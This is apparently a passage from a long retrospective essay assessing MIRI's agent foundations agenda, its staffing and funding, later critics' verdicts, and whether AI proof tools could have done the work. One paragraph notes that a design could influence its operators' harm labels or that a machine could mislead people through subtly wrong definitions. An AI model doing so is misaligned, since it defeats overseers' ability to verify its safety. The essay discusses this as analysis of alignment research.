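MIRI may also have studied the wrong kind of system. Engineers built today's most capable systems by training large networks, and nobody writes the decision procedure of such a network. A theory of ideal agents might still describe what training produces. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches for whatever scores well on some goal, but a system can be very useful without such a search. They also acknowledged assuming that this kind of search would give a system coherent goals. Researchers can't say how much of MIRI's agenda applies to trained networks until they know how closely those networks resemble ideal agents.

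This failure was one possibility among several in 2014, when it was still unclear which methods would lead to human-level AI. By 2017 it was the most foreseeable of the four. Open Philanthropy's advisors had raised it as their firmest objection, and MIRI's staff had moved towards the same view of how an early AI would be built.

The last explanation is that too few people worked on the agenda. Three researchers in 2015 were never likely to finish a theory that MIRI thought might take decades, and this was foreseeable in 2014. Lack of money was part of the cause at first, but not later. MIRI received so much support in 2020 and 2021, and had reduced its research ambitions so far, that it ran no formal fundraiser for years afterwards. Its staff said they lacked people with promising new ideas and managers who could lead a project without much supervision. MIRI could not have hired either quickly,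 even with more money, and it made the shortage worse by choosing to hire people who closely shared its taste in research.

It matters which explanation is right, because a theory that arrives late reflects less badly on its supporters than a finished theory nobody can apply. Logical induction is the best test, since it was finished in 2016. Ten years later, its uses are still theoretical. Within ten years of Shannon's paper, Soares's favourite precedent, programmers had written working chess programs based on its search trees. The comparison is a little unfair because logical induction was never meant to be a program, but it should still lower anyone's estimate of how readily such results apply. The lack of practical uses counts more against MIRI's expectations in 2017 than against its decision in 2013, when part of the purpose was to find out what this kind of research could produce.

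### Verdicts since MIRI's withdrawal

People who look back on the agenda mostly agree about what happened, but they give very different accounts of what went wrong.

| Who | When | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2024 | Alignment research, its own and everyone else's, was too slow to prevent disaster. |
| Wei Dai, who had long argued with MIRI about strategy | 2025 | The plan to build a Friendly AI was a bad one, even on the arguments available in 2013. |
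| A former MIRI research associate who contributed to the early theory of cooperating programs | 2026 | Agent foundations is enjoyable mathematics with little connection to the AI now being developed. |
| A defender of research on existing systems | 2026 | Events have vindicated the people who expected to learn safety from systems like today's. |
| A theorist whom MIRI used to fund | After MIRI gave up the work | Any serious approach to alignment needs the agenda's broad goals. |
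| A researcher who took up agent foundations around 2024 | 2026 | It is the only part of alignment research that is reliably good to promote. |

Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) addresses the quality of the decision most directly. Dai expects MIRI's defenders to say that nobody could have known how hard alignment was, so the plan was worth trying. He answers that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy. A small team could never be sure it had found every hidden problem, so it would either be careful and never switch its machine on, which made the plan pointless, or switch it on anyway, which made the plan reckless. Dai adds that success would have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have agreed to. He cannot fairly be accused of hindsight, because in 2004 he was already urging the institute to publicise the dangers of unsafe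 AI and explore other approaches.

One participant in the discussion replied that MIRI's supporters knew the plan was very bad but thought every other plan was worse. He or she argued that other projects would face the same hidden problems and concentrate power in much the same way, so Dai needed to show that some alternative was better. Another participant, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, questioned whether this had been the plan. He remembered MIRI trying to make technical progress, build a research field around the problem and improve the judgement of important decision makers. MIRI's 2013 bylaws mention building such an AI, but only "as necessary".

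Dai objects to the last step, in which somebody builds and starts the machine. An unfinished theory of logical uncertainty doesn't involve that step, so failing at agent foundations was fairly safe in that respect. But Yudkowsky had said in 2013 that he saw little hope in bringing finished results to a reckless project, so his case for the theory depended on a careful project that would use it. Dai's argument is a real problem for that case, but much less of one for Muehlhauser's reasons, which were about attracting able people and learning from the attempt.

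The other disagreement in the table is about whether a theory of intelligence is possible. One critic argued in 2026 that intelligence is probably too complicated to be described by anything like the laws of physics, so any theory will depend on wildly unrealistic assumptions. The researcher who had recently taken up agent foundations replied that the same doubt would have seemed reasonable before Newton, Darwin or Turing. This reply has the same weakness as Soares's examples from the history of mathematics, because it leaves out subjects that looked messy and turned out to be messy. It is a good reason not to rule out a theory, but it doesn't justify expecting one soon.

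The same researcher had a better answer to the claim of vindication. People who favoured work on existing systems predicted that AI would become very powerful without any fundamental new insight into intelligence, and events have strongly supported that prediction. This makes their research strategy more relevant, but does not show that it can make such systems safe.

The theorist whom MIRI used to fund thinks its withdrawal did unfair damage, because when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of this kind was hopeless. In the theorist's view, MIRI had made important progress but missed the chance to make much more, partly because it neglected existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. Outside reviewers had made a similar complaint in 2016, so the criticism was not just an excuse thought up later. The theorist also admitted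 to having felt uncomfortable criticising MIRI while it was paying them.

This is a fair defence of the subject and a fairly serious criticism of MIRI. The results of a programme run by a dozen people with similar tastes are weaker evidence about the whole approach than the programme's reputation suggests. But MIRI's leaders also had other reasons for their pessimism, and they were at least as pessimistic about everyone else's research. For someone who doesn't share that general pessimism, MIRI's exit is not strong evidence against agent foundations in particular.

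### Could machines have done the theory?

MIRI chose problems partly because it thought people could not safely leave them to a machine. In 2013 Karnofsky proposed waiting for better AI, which he expected to bring better tools for the research. Some of those tools now exist. AI systems have produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Such tools should make it easier to prove a clearly stated theorem than it was when a handful of people at MIRI were writing a few papers a year. Karnofsky correctly predicted that better tools would come, and Ord was right to warn that they might make early specialist work look inefficient.

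How much time this would have saved MIRI depends on how much of its work consisted of proof. Suppose a theory takes 200 researcher-years, and machines can do all the proofs with almost no researcher time. That leaves 50 researcher-years if proofs are three-quarters of the work, and 150 if they are a quarter. The lower share seems more accurate for agent foundations. Soares said that one of the proofs Open Philanthropy reviewed had taken less than a week, and with logical induction the hard part was finding a criterion worth proving things about.

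The same distinction limits how much trust a checked proof deserves. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions capture what people meant. Suppose a machine proves that a new design will never take an action its operators have labelled harmful. Even a flawless proof is of little use if the design can do damage in ways nobody thought to label, or can influence the labels. This hardly matters for a famous conjecture, because mathematicians agreed on the statement long ago. In alignment, getting the statement right is most of the problem, and a machine could mislead people more easily with a subtly wrong definition than with a false proof.

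MIRI's claim was always about whether machines could be trusted with this research, not whether they could do it. Better proof tools therefore barely affect that claim, but they weaken the case for having people spend decades on the proofs. They suggest that people could choose the definitions while machines do most of the deriving. Whether that is safe depends on whether people can judge definitions that a machine helped them find. Nobody in 2013 could have planned around these tools with any confidence, and a fast takeoff would have left little time to use them.

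### What else could the people and money have done?

The research was also a bad use of resources if the same people and money would have done more good elsewhere. MIRI spent about $5.5 million from 2015 to 2017. At the cost per researcher implied by Open Philanthropy's 2016 figures, that would have paid for roughly 15 to 22 researcher-years of other work, such as experiments with existing systems. The 620 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count do that much work in about two weeks. Early experiments might have been worth far more than later ones, because they could have shaped the field, but the sum was too small to have displaced a great deal of research.

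The money probably would not have gone to better safety research elsewhere, either. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times its grant to MIRI that year, so MIRI's grant was not the reason other groups were short of funds. MIRI also expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years of its new work on policy and communications, the main alternative to alignment research. Some of the money that donors gave for alignment research has therefore become available for that work.

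The people were harder to replace. Some of the mathematicians would probably have gone into universities or software companies and done nothing about AI risk, so having them work on the agenda took little away from other work on the problem. Others could have worked on machine learning, and the 2016 agenda shows that several were willing to. Larks doubted that they would have been especially good at it. The biggest loss was probably the time of Yudkowsky and Soares, who could write persuasively about the danger but spent much of a decade mainly on research.

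Before 2013 MIRI concentrated on building communities concerned with the risks of AI, and it might well have continued. But outreach was also risky. In a footnote, Dai recalls that Shane Legg first met the idea of human-level AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and co-founded DeepMind after Yudkowsky introduced him to an investor. Dai thinks the plan to build Friendly AI encouraged DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. One of his critics replied that publicity about powerful AI was a much more likely cause than MIRI's attempt to build it. If the critic is right, MIRI could have made things worse by doing more outreach and less mathematics.

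Dai preferred to invest in human intelligence, for instance through embryo selection, and to delay AI until the people born that way were old enough to work on the problem. But the smartest people alive already do more to advance AI than to make it safe, and more of them might speed up both kinds of work. The plan would also have needed several decades, much like agent foundations.

An earlier campaign to slow AI down would have been the most valuable alternative, judging by what MIRI now believes. Few people would have listened in 2013, but ten years of preparation might have made the 2023 campaign stronger. A few people could have worked on this from the start without taking much away from the mathematical research.
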